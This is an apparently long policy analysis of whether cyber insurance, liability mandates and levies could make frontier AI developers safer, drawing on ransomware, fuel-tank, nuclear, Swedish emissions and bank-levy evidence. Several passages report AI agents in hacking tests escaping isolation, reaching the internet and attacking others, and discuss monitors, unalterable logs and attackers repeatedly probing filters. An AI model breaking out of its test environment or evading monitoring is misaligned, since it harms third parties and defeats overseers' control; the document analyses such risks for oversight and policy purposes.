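The best evidence that insurers can change behaviour comes from their response to ransomware claims, which jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Their questionnaires had been superficial, but according to The Stack's *How the cyber insurance industry has shaped the ransomware landscape*, insurers began to ask whether a company encrypted its backups and kept them separate from its main systems, when it had last tested its recovery plan, and how quickly it installed important updates. Backups matter because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay a ransom.

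Trout reports that insurers also came to require multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. Companies that wanted cover had few alternatives, since most insurers required the same things.

Cyber insurance probably led many companies to adopt these controls sooner, but it is much harder to say how much sooner. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard, but offers no data. Others were pushing for it at the same time, including President Biden, who ordered federal agencies to adopt it in May 2021.

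Insurers' results improved afterwards. Trout shows that the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level. But the ratio could have fallen without any improvement in security. If an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims doubles its prices, and claims stay the same, its loss ratio falls from 70% to 35%. Higher deductibles also lower the ratio, by leaving more of each loss with the customer. Ransomware was still the leading cause of cyber claims in 2024, according to the reinsurer Munich Re.

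Trout attributes the bad years to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and argues that insurers failed to foresee a pandemic more than they misjudged cyber risk. That is only part of the explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019. Insurers responded within a year or two, faster than most legislation. But they responded only after losing money, and a developer's insurer might wait decades for its first large loss.

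### Comparing companies with and without insurance

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) estimated that, among large American public companies, the odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for those with cyber insurance, after adjusting for size, debt and other differences. If insurance improves security, insured companies should suffer fewer successful attacks than similar uninsured ones.

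That estimate is very uncertain. The analysis had only 547 observations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no difference to odds more than six times as high. The study also had no list of policyholders, so it counted a company as insured if its annual report said so or used cybersecurity terms close to the word "insurance". A company worried about hackers is more likely to write such a sentence. Above all, companies that expect to be attacked have more reason to buy insurance, so their higher risk may be why they were insured.

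Oyima-Antseleve suggests that companies were buying insurance in place of better defences, but the study's spending data do not support this. Insured companies did not spend significantly less than others, and the only measures available were total overheads and research budgets, in which cybersecurity is a small item. Such moral hazard is still plausible, because insurers bear part of the loss from a breach. After its 2013 breach, for example, the retailer Target recovered $90 million of its $252 million loss from insurers.

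Anna Cartwright and colleagues found that businesses with insurance had significantly better security, according to a summary by the Geneva Association. But insurers turn away applicants with poor security, and careful managers are more likely to buy both insurance and good defences. Either would produce the difference even if insurers never persuaded any customers to improve their security.

A better method is to follow the same companies before and after they buy insurance. The broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen did this using more than ten years of data on Marsh clients with revenue under $1 billion. They matched companies whose ransomware risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that never did. Marsh's *MythBusters* reports no evidence that buying insurance made an attack more likely.

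Marsh, which sells insurance, presents this finding as good news for buyers. It is less encouraging for anyone hoping that insurance improves security, because the study does not report that attacks became less likely either. But the study could have missed a real improvement. Companies may tighten their security in the year before they apply, to qualify for insurance. A client without cyber insurance also has less reason to tell its broker about an attack, which would make uninsured companies look safer than they are. The summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell how large an effect the study could have detected. The study also measured only how often attacks happened and not how much they cost, which is where backups would help most.

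A study of American car insurance shows what better evidence would look like. Some insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting a device monitor their driving. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to accept, and that monitoring then made those who accepted 30% safer still. None of these cyber studies separates selection from the effect of insurance as clearly, so I would not put a number on how much cyber insurance has improved security, and the improvement could be zero.

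### Ransoms and other people's losses

Cyber insurance can also affect companies other than the policyholder. If insured victims pay larger ransoms, criminals have more money and more reason to attack others. Cartwright and colleagues found that victims of severe attacks were more likely to pay if insured. In 2021, the insurer AXA stopped selling new policies in France that covered ransoms, after French officials raised this concern.

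Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, shows that the effect depends on what the policy pays for. Let b be the harm to a company if it refuses to pay, R the amount its insurer would contribute to a ransom, and B the amount its insurer would pay if it refused. The largest ransom the company will accept is then

b + R − B

Suppose refusing to pay a ransom would cost a clinic $5 million. Without insurance, it would pay a ransom of up to $5 million. If its policy covers $3 million of a ransom and nothing else, criminals can demand up to $8 million. If the policy instead pays $4 million towards the clinic's losses when it refuses, criminals can get at most $1 million, and they may make more by selling the stolen data.

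This assumes that criminals know what the policy says. Some look for a copy on the victim's network before setting the ransom. Perdikakis finds that insurance can raise ransoms and leave companies worse off when criminals cannot see the policy and the victim is short of cash. He suggests a legal cap on cover for ransoms. The model leaves out any effect of insurance on security, so it cannot show whether insurance has improved security overall. But it shows that two policies with the same premium and limit can have opposite effects on third parties.

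### Whether Trout's reply is enough

Trout replies, as in his case for a mandate, that insurers can require safeguards they cannot price precisely, and that even crude premiums restrain risky activity.

Multi-factor authentication supports the argument about safeguards, because an insurer can see that it is worth requiring without knowing whether it prevents 30% or 60% of break-ins. Some precautions for AI are just as obvious. In a 2025 IBM survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked proper controls on who could access it, though the figure would mean more alongside the share of other companies that lacked them. An insurer also would not need claims data to insist that a developer stop a hacking test when the AI agents being tested reach the internet.

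It would still need to know whether the developer really did so. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have told an insurer that it isolated its hacking tests and monitored its agents, and both answers would have been broadly true. But the isolation failed, and staff let the run continue after the monitoring raised an alert. A condition that the insurer checks with a questionnaire would have changed nothing. Trout's reply therefore addresses the difficulty of pricing but not that of inspection.

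He has a partial answer to that too, because cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. The evidence conflicts on how well such scans predict breaches. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security from the outside, says that those with its worst grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its best. Oyima-Antseleve found almost no relationship between the company's scores and breaches, though the sample was small. Even an outside scan that could find an unpatched server at OpenAI could not detect that a manager had misunderstood an alert.

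The argument about crude premiums is weaker. Trout points out that insurers as a group have priced cyber risk well enough to stay profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of cyber premiums. But that figure leaves out much of the damage, such as Merck's claim of about $1.4 billion for NotPetya, which it made under its property policies. Even if insurers price the total risk correctly, that is little evidence that careful customers pay less than careless ones, as Trout acknowledges.

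A crude premium also discourages only the activity used to calculate it. Most cyber premiums depend on revenue, and a developer earns no revenue from an internal test. If insurers had charged OpenAI by revenue, it could have run ten times as many hacking tests in July for the same premium.

A flat charge per test would be better, but the developer would still have no reason to isolate the tests it ran and would drop some that would be worth running safely.

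On balance, Trout shows that insurers could influence developers without the precise pricing that Schwarcz and Wolff consider necessary. He does not show, or claim, that they would do so by default. Both sides want laws that require companies to disclose incidents, because insurers cannot act on failures they don't know about.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 is a new test of what insurers learned from ransomware, but the results will take time to appear. Cyber policies usually last a year, so if renewals are spread evenly, only about a quarter of customers would have renewed between the start of September and the start of December. Most will see any new prices and conditions in 2027.

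The AI exclusions that state regulators approved are a separate matter, mainly a response to losses from AI that policyholders themselves use. Allen dates the report of those approvals to April, months before the rise. The exclusions could still affect victims of these attacks if cyber policies come to include wording as broad as W. R. Berkley's, which could extend to criminals' use of AI.

Higher prices alone would be weak evidence that insurers are improving security. Better evidence would be a growing price difference between customers with good and bad defences, or insurers checking that customers meet their conditions instead of only asking. Insurers have less reason than in 2020 to say they do not know what to require, since Britain's NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw. Trout expects insurers to have more power to impose conditions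 when cover is scarce and expensive, as it was after the ransomware losses. They may relax those conditions when they are competing for customers.

### From insuring victims to insuring developers

Most cyber policies cover the companies that attackers break into, while a mandate would cover the developers whose models do the damage. A company already has a strong reason to avoid being hacked, so an insurer can add only a little to it, and may weaken it by paying for the loss. A developer has much less reason to protect strangers, so insurance under a mandate could improve its incentives more, provided that the law makes the developer liable.

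Protecting a potential victim can also shift the harm elsewhere. If a clinic installs multi-factor authentication, criminals may simply attack the clinic next door. The first clinic's insurer saves money even if the total harm is unchanged. When a developer contains its own agents, nobody else gets attacked in place of the intended victim. (The advantage is smaller for misuse of a hosted model, because criminals who lose access can switch to a downloadable one.)

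The small number of developers makes serious inspection affordable. A company buying $5 million of cyber cover might pay $25,000 a year, at the top of the usual price range. If the insurer spent 5% of that on assessing the customer, the $1,250 would pay for a questionnaire and perhaps an automated scan. The same share of the $120 million premium on a $2 billion policy for the hypothetical developer would be $6 million, enough to pay for a permanent team of engineers with access to the developer's test records. Competition between insurers would also matter less, at least if the law required strict inspections or only one insurer sold the cover.

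But an insurer with few customers has a harder time learning from claims. Cyber insurers have thousands of policyholders and still do not know which safeguards work best. If five developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, their insurer would receive a claim about once every 20 years. The insurer would have to learn from near misses instead, such as the alerts that OpenAI's staff received in May and June, and developers would have to be willing to report them.

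The experience of cyber insurance is most worrying here. A developer's policy would be liability insurance, so a future victim could use any document about a near miss in court. An insurer facing a $2 billion claim would have an even stronger reason than a cyber insurer to put lawyers in charge and keep the findings secret. A liability insurer might well have advised OpenAI against the technical report and the METR investigation that LASST later used in its lawsuit.

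Trout proposes strict liability as a remedy, because a developer that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding its carelessness. He points to workers' compensation laws, which in the 1910s made American employers responsible for injuries at work, and to the 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers and better machinery both contributed to that fall, but the timing alone does not show how much each mattered.

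Even under strict liability, a developer could gain by hiding that its model was involved. Victims of a break-in usually know they were attacked, but often not by whom. A mandate would therefore need a legal duty to report incidents and near misses to a regulator, and a rule that neither the insurer nor its lawyers can withhold the facts. To encourage honesty, Congress could limit the use of those reports in lawsuits, as it has done for some transport accident investigations. Victims would still be free to prove the same facts from other records.

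## Evidence from pollution, nuclear power and banking

Governments have long made other hazardous industries pay for the harm they do to others, and researchers have better records of leaking fuel tanks and factory emissions than of cyber attacks. Charges seem to have worked well for petrol stations in Michigan and power plants in Sweden, where outsiders could measure the risk and firms knew how to reduce it. European banks, however, cut the borrowing that governments taxed but took more risk elsewhere.

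### Liability for firms that can go bankrupt

Texas has long required oil and gas companies to plug old wells and clean up pollution, but a small producer could escape both duties by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s the state began to require a bond or similar guarantee, so that someone else would pay if the producer did not. "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow" (Judson Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study the effects of this change. About 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, mostly small companies that tended to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average. Environmental problems, including groundwater contamination, fell sharply.

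The producers had always been liable for this damage, so liability alone had evidently not been enough. The guarantees may have worked because the companies selling them could turn away careless producers, or because the producers that stayed had more to lose.

Rich companies can also make themselves poor on paper. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in "The Limits of Limited Liability" (2021), found that toxic emissions then rose by 5–9% at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. (Plants report these emissions themselves, so the true increase could be different.)

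A frontier developer could try the same thing by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary. If the hypothetical developer moved the model behind the rare attack into a company with $50 million in assets, and courts respected the separation, its expected payment would fall from $20 million a year to $500,000. This is a serious problem with Avi-Yonah's idea of putting each AI system in its own corporation.

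In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) identify the same weakness among small owners of underground fuel tanks. Fines after a leak deter too little because owners can declare bankruptcy, and owners may ignore rules that require precautions. They find that insurance can lead owners to take the right amount of care when both fines and rules fail.

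### Flat and risk-based prices for petrol tanks

The best test of that idea began with a 1988 federal rule that required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered every owner for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank per year, and got most of their money from a petrol tax. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required tank owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

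Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. At one large insurer in 2004, a year's cover cost as little as $185 for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10–20%. At these prices, a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while spending the money a year sooner would cost it roughly $2,700. In Illinois, the same station paid a flat fee, so replacing the tanks early would not have reduced it.

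Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch, using records of about 236,000 tanks:

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
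| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did. Over eight years, that difference comes to roughly 3,200 leaks, which would have cost $400 million to clean up at $125,000 each. This estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, or 27% of those Michigan would otherwise have had.

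About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Those in Michigan removed tanks, especially old ones, while stations in the other two states kept more and more tanks past the age of 20. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan and Illinois lost about the same share of their stations, but those that closed in Michigan had been leakier.

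The main weakness is that only one state switched, so anything else that reduced leaks in Michigan after 1995 would look like an effect of insurance. Michigan's tanks were already older, and a federal deadline in 1998 forced owners everywhere to upgrade or close old tanks, which may have reduced leaks more in Michigan. Installation dates were missing for 14% of the tanks in Michigan and 53% in Illinois, which makes the breakdown between open and closed stations less reliable but does not affect the count of leaks.

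Yin and colleagues doubt that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before purchasing a petrol station. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and the researchers wanted someone to repeat the study in those states.

Tank owners had cover both before and after the switch, so the study is mainly about how to price cover. It supports a risk-based levy or government backstop almost as much as private insurance, and Yin and colleagues suggest that public funds could adopt risk-based prices too. But the managers of a public fund may find it hard to enforce its rules. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told them that fund managers did not always use their power to refuse payment to owners who broke the technical rules. Owners and legislators saw the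 money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay left the leaked fuel in the ground. Managers of a government backstop for AI would come under similar pressure if enforcing its safety conditions meant denying compensation to a hacked hospital.

### Pollution insurance in China

Evidence from China is mixed. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used the staged introduction of China's policies on pollution liability insurance to compare changes at firms already subject to them with changes at other firms. They found that the policies significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat water pollution. The reduction was smaller in regions with strict supervision, as one would expect if moral hazard was the cause. However, if officials started in places where pollution was already getting worse, the comparison would overstate the harm from insurance.

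Trout cites a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues as evidence that the same kind of insurance reduced pollution, though only weakly. This result and Chen's could both be right, because Shi's team looked at emissions and Chen's looked at treatment. A factory that treats less of its waste can still emit less if it produces less.

Shenzhen went further and made the insurance compulsory for electroplating and circuit board factories. Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, compared these factories with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no mandate. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%. This implies a typical firm would otherwise have had about two violations every three years.

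Only about half of the firms obeyed the mandate, but the others improved too. The version published in 2026 attributes this to all the firms expecting their past violations to affect the premium they would eventually pay. The 2024 version also found that insured firms had about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, and attributed this mainly to moral hazard. If so, insurance made its buyers somewhat careless, but the prospect of a higher premium improved all the firms' behaviour by much more.

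Uninsured firms may also have improved because Shenzhen tightened its control of these factories when it introduced the mandate. Violations would then have fallen whether or not anyone bought insurance. The comparison accounts for a crackdown on every industry in the city, or on these industries in both cities, but not for one aimed only at Shenzhen's electroplaters and circuit board makers. The researchers also counted only recorded violations, which can miss pollution.

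Trout concludes from the literature that pollution insurance reduces harm mostly when the risk is catastrophic, citing the petrol tank study. But that study is a poor example of catastrophic risk, because Michigan had hundreds of leaks a year at around $125,000 each. They look much more like the hypothetical developer's 200 ordinary attacks than its $10 billion one. Michigan and Shenzhen suggest instead that firms improve their safety when they expect it to lower the price of their insurance.

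### Nuclear insurers and their inspections

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an insurer that inspects a few very dangerous customers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells cover only to the nuclear industry. Trout reports that ANI permanently employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts each premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on the inspections.

These sums are small for a power company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, has put the average liability premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.3 million a year. A hypothetical 20% increase after a bad inspection would add about $260,000, which would not buy much safety equipment for a reactor. ANI's influence probably comes more from its engineers' advice and the legal requirement for plants to have cover than from its premiums.

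The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they formed in response to the Three Mile Island accident. It covers damage to their own plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. A separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, sends teams to inspect and grade each plant, and the grades affect what the plant pays the mutual. Trout and his colleagues want frontier developers to build roughly the same arrangement.

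Nobody appears to have measured how much either insurer improved safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the federal regulator had tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. Every commercial plant had to carry liability insurance, so there was no uninsured group for comparison. Trout reports wide agreement among scholars that mutuals prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers, and says that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, but a list of successes doesn't show how often mutuals fail.

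A nuclear mutual also has an easier task than an AI mutual would, because a nuclear accident destroys the operator's own plant, so an operator that protects its investment also protects its neighbours. After the Three Mile Island accident, the cleanup cost about $1 billion and the owner lost the reactor for good, while liability insurers paid less than a tenth of that sum in claims and legal costs. By contrast, OpenAI's models worked as well after the attack on Hugging Face as before it. An AI mutual would mostly insure against harm to other people, and its members would care about that harm only as far as the law made them pay for it.

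### Sweden's metered charge

Sweden has come about as close as any country to the charge Pigou had in mind. Since 1992, large boilers and gas turbines have paid a charge, initially 40 kronor, for every kilogram they emit of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain. The plants measure their emissions continuously, and the government returns nearly all the money to them in proportion to the energy they produce. At the original rate, if the average plant emits 0.25 kilograms per megawatt-hour, a plant that emits 0.40 pays a net 6 kronor per megawatt-hour, and one that emits 0.10 receives 6 kronor.

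Plants responded quickly to Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxide emissions. According to a case study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 7% of them had equipment or other measures for reducing these emissions in 1992, and 62% did a year later. Emissions per unit of energy roughly halved between 1992 and 2007. Lena Höglund Isaksson examined 114 plants in "Abatement costs in response to the Swedish charge on nitrogen oxide emissions" (2005) and found that a large part of the reduction had cost little or nothing. Operators could often cut emissions by adjusting how a boiler burned its fuel, once they had a meter to measure the effect. Some of the reduction was therefore due to the meters rather than the charge.

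It is hard to say how much the charge reduced emissions, because no similar group of large Swedish plants was exempt from it. Local permits also limited emissions in the same years, and records from before 1992 are poor because few plants had meters.

The refund would make an AI levy easier for developers to accept, since the industry would pay nothing overall. Suppose five developers like the hypothetical one each pay $90 million and receive $90 million back. If one of them halves its expected harm, it pays $45 million. The total falls to $405 million and each developer's refund to $81 million, so the careful developer ends the year $36 million ahead. That gain equals 80% of the $45 million of harm it prevented, compared with 20% under the flat token rate from the levy section.

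But a refunded AI levy would give victims no money, and a developer of average safety would pay nothing overall, however much risky work it did. Sweden accepted the second drawback partly to stop production moving to smaller plants outside its scheme. Refunding an AI levy would have a similar advantage, because the price of hosted models would rise less than under an unrefunded levy, and fewer customers would switch to downloaded models that aren't monitored.

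A bigger difficulty is that frontier AI has no equivalent of the meter that measures pollution in a chimney. A regulator could count how often AI agents break out of their tests, but it would rely on logs that the developer keeps and may misread, as OpenAI misread its own in July.

### What banks did about the bank levies

After the 2008 financial crisis, 14 members of the European Union introduced levies on banks. Most taxed borrowing, because a bank that relies on borrowed money can fail after fairly small losses, and its failure harms others. The aim was to make banks use more equity, meaning their shareholders' money.

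Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2015), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, studied more than 2,700 European banks from 2004 to 2012. They compared banks that faced a levy on borrowing with banks that did not, and also compared banks that faced different rates. Banks that faced a levy raised more equity, but they also bought riskier assets, which offset about half of the improvement.

The offset follows from how regulators measure a bank's safety:

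capital ratio = (capital ÷ assets) ÷ average risk weight

Riskier assets have higher risk weights. Suppose a bank has €5 of capital for every €100 of assets and an average risk weight of 50%, which gives it a capital ratio of 10%. If a levy leads it to raise its capital to €6, the ratio rises to 12%. But if it also moves into riskier assets and its average risk weight rises to 54.5%, the ratio rises only to 11%, half the gain. The levy made borrowing more expensive but did not charge for risky assets, so banks borrowed less and took on riskier assets instead.

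The effect was also weakest among high-risk banks, which reduced their total risk little or not at all, while banks that were already fairly safe became safer. Devereux and colleagues suggest that banks confident of a government rescue have less reason to respond. This is a concern for a levy on frontier developers, because the firm most willing to take risks may also respond least to a charge.

These results are less certain than the number of banks suggests. Regulators' risk weights are imperfect and banks can manipulate them, so the researchers also measured risk using loan losses and swings in share prices and trading returns, and found similar results. Countries chose whether to introduce a levy, and several were rescuing their banks in the same years. When the researchers allowed for events that affected whole regions of Europe, the extra asset risk cancelled out the entire improvement.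 The abstract published in 2019 is accordingly more cautious, and places "any reduction in total risk" among banks that posed little or no threat.

Austria's levy could hardly change banks' behaviour. It charged them from 2011 to 2013 according to their 2010 balance sheets, and parliament passed it so late in 2010 that they had almost no time to adjust. An AI levy based on the previous year's tokens or safety grade would have a milder version of this problem, because it would reward a developer only after a delay.

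A frontier developer would have more ways than a bank to move its risk outside a levy. If the levy covered hosted models, the developer could publish weights instead. If it covered hacking tests, the developer could measure the same abilities in a test of general programming. Suppose the hypothetical developer cut the expected harm from the taxed activity by $30 million a year, but half of that harm reappeared in an untaxed activity. The public would gain $15 million, but the levy would fall as if the public had gained $30 million. Devereux and colleagues recommend adjusting the bank levies for the riskiness of assets, and the equivalent for AI is to charge for all four routes from a model to a loss.

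### How well frontier AI meets the conditions

Charges reduced harm when outsiders could see the risk, the price followed each firm's conduct and firms knew what to do about it. Frequent losses also helped insurers learn what to charge for. AI meets these conditions better when the developer's own agents do the damage than when criminals do:

| Condition | Example | Developer's own agents attack | Criminals misuse a hosted model |
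|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the risk | Age of a tank, meter in a chimney | Partly, by inspecting tests and logs | Poorly, because victims seldom know which model was behind an attack |
| The price follows the firm's conduct | Michigan's premiums, Sweden's charge | Possible, if an inspector grades each developer | Possible for safeguards, but not for the harm itself |
| Firms know the remedy | Double-walled tanks, boiler adjustments | Mostly, since a developer can isolate a test and stop it after an alarm | Partly, since filters also block defenders |
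| Losses are frequent | Hundreds of leaks a year in Michigan | Not for catastrophes, but perhaps for near misses | Yes, but few can be traced to one developer |
| The insurer has a lot at stake | Nuclear liability cover | Yes, under a $2 billion mandate | No, because the developer can pay for ordinary attacks itself |

The last condition matters less when the first one holds. Michigan's insurers had thousands of customers and perhaps $1 million at stake on each leak, but they still set sensible premiums because anyone can check a tank's age. An insurer needs its own engineers when the danger is hard to see, as it is at a reactor or in an AI company's test environment.

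Near misses could partly make up for the shortage of catastrophes. The petrol tank study covered about 26,000 facilities in Michigan for eight years after the switch, or 208,000 facility-years. Five frontier developers provide only five developer-years of data annually. But if each developer ran 1,000 hacking tests a year and agents broke out of 1% of them, an insurer would see about 50 escapes a year. If a new safeguard cut that to 25, the insurer could be fairly confident within a year that the safeguard worked.

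The insurer would have to learn about the escapes, though. A tank owner who hides a leak can expect a buyer or an inspector to find it in the soil, but a developer can hide an escape by deleting a log. If each reported escape raises the premium, the developer also has a reason not to look for escapes. The premium should therefore depend at least as much on how well the developer monitors its tests as on how many escapes it reports.

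Another problem is the delay between a careless act and its discovery. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to ruinous lawsuits decades later. By then it was too late for insurers to use premiums to improve behaviour, and some of the firms responsible had disappeared. Most cyber attacks are discovered much sooner, but OpenAI took months to discover some of what its agents had done. By the time a claim over stolen model weights reached court, the developer might have changed all of its security practices.

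### Attackers who adapt

Rust does not search for the thinnest part of a tank. A criminal who wants to misuse a model will keep trying until something works, so a safeguard that does well in an inspection may prevent much less harm than its score implies. If a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance that an attacker gets through at least once in n attempts is

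1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is 87%. If the filter blocks 99.9%, the chance is 18%. An insurer that treated the two filters as nearly the same would badly misprice the risk. In practice, the attempts are not independent. Once one criminal finds a way past the filter, others can copy it, so a premium that was right when it was set may be far too low within days.

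Criminals can also switch models, whereas replacing a leaking tank in Michigan did not make another tank leak. If criminals moved from strict developers to lax ones, a study comparing the two groups could find a large difference in misuse even though total misuse had hardly changed. Regulators would therefore have to look at total attacks as well as each developer's record.

Criminals also respond to kidnap insurance, since a kidnapper may prefer an insured victim, whose family can pay more. Trout cites some anecdotal evidence that banning this insurance reduced kidnapping, but also notes that insurers in the main markets where it is legal have worked hard to limit the problem. Frontier developers' insurers might similarly have to share what they learn about new ways past safeguards, even with competitors.

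The comparison fits a developer's own agents better. These agents also search for gaps, as the July attack showed, and a more capable model will find more of them. But the developer decides whether to run the test and can stop it at any time, and no one has that control over a criminal gang.

### Models that change faster than prices

In 1997, insurers in Michigan were still pricing coverage for fuel tanks installed in 1975. They had two decades of experience with how bare steel corrodes, and a new double-walled tank would prevent leaks for 30 years. A frontier model, by contrast, may be out of date within months, and its successor can have abilities that insurers did not account for in their prices.

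Suppose a regulator sets the hypothetical developer's levy in January at $90 million for the year, and a new model released at the end of March doubles the yearly rate of expected harm. The year's levy would then be $67.5 million too low. It would also have given the developer no reason to delay the release until its safeguards were ready. A new assessment before each major release, as Weil proposes for insurance, would fix both problems if the inspectors could finish in time.

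Safeguards go out of date too. If an insurer gave a discount for a particular filter, criminals might be able to misuse the next model with requests that the filter could not recognise. Insurers and regulators would do better to reward practices that remain useful when the model changes, such as cutting off internet access during tests, keeping logs that the agents cannot alter, and giving someone outside the research team the power to stop a run.
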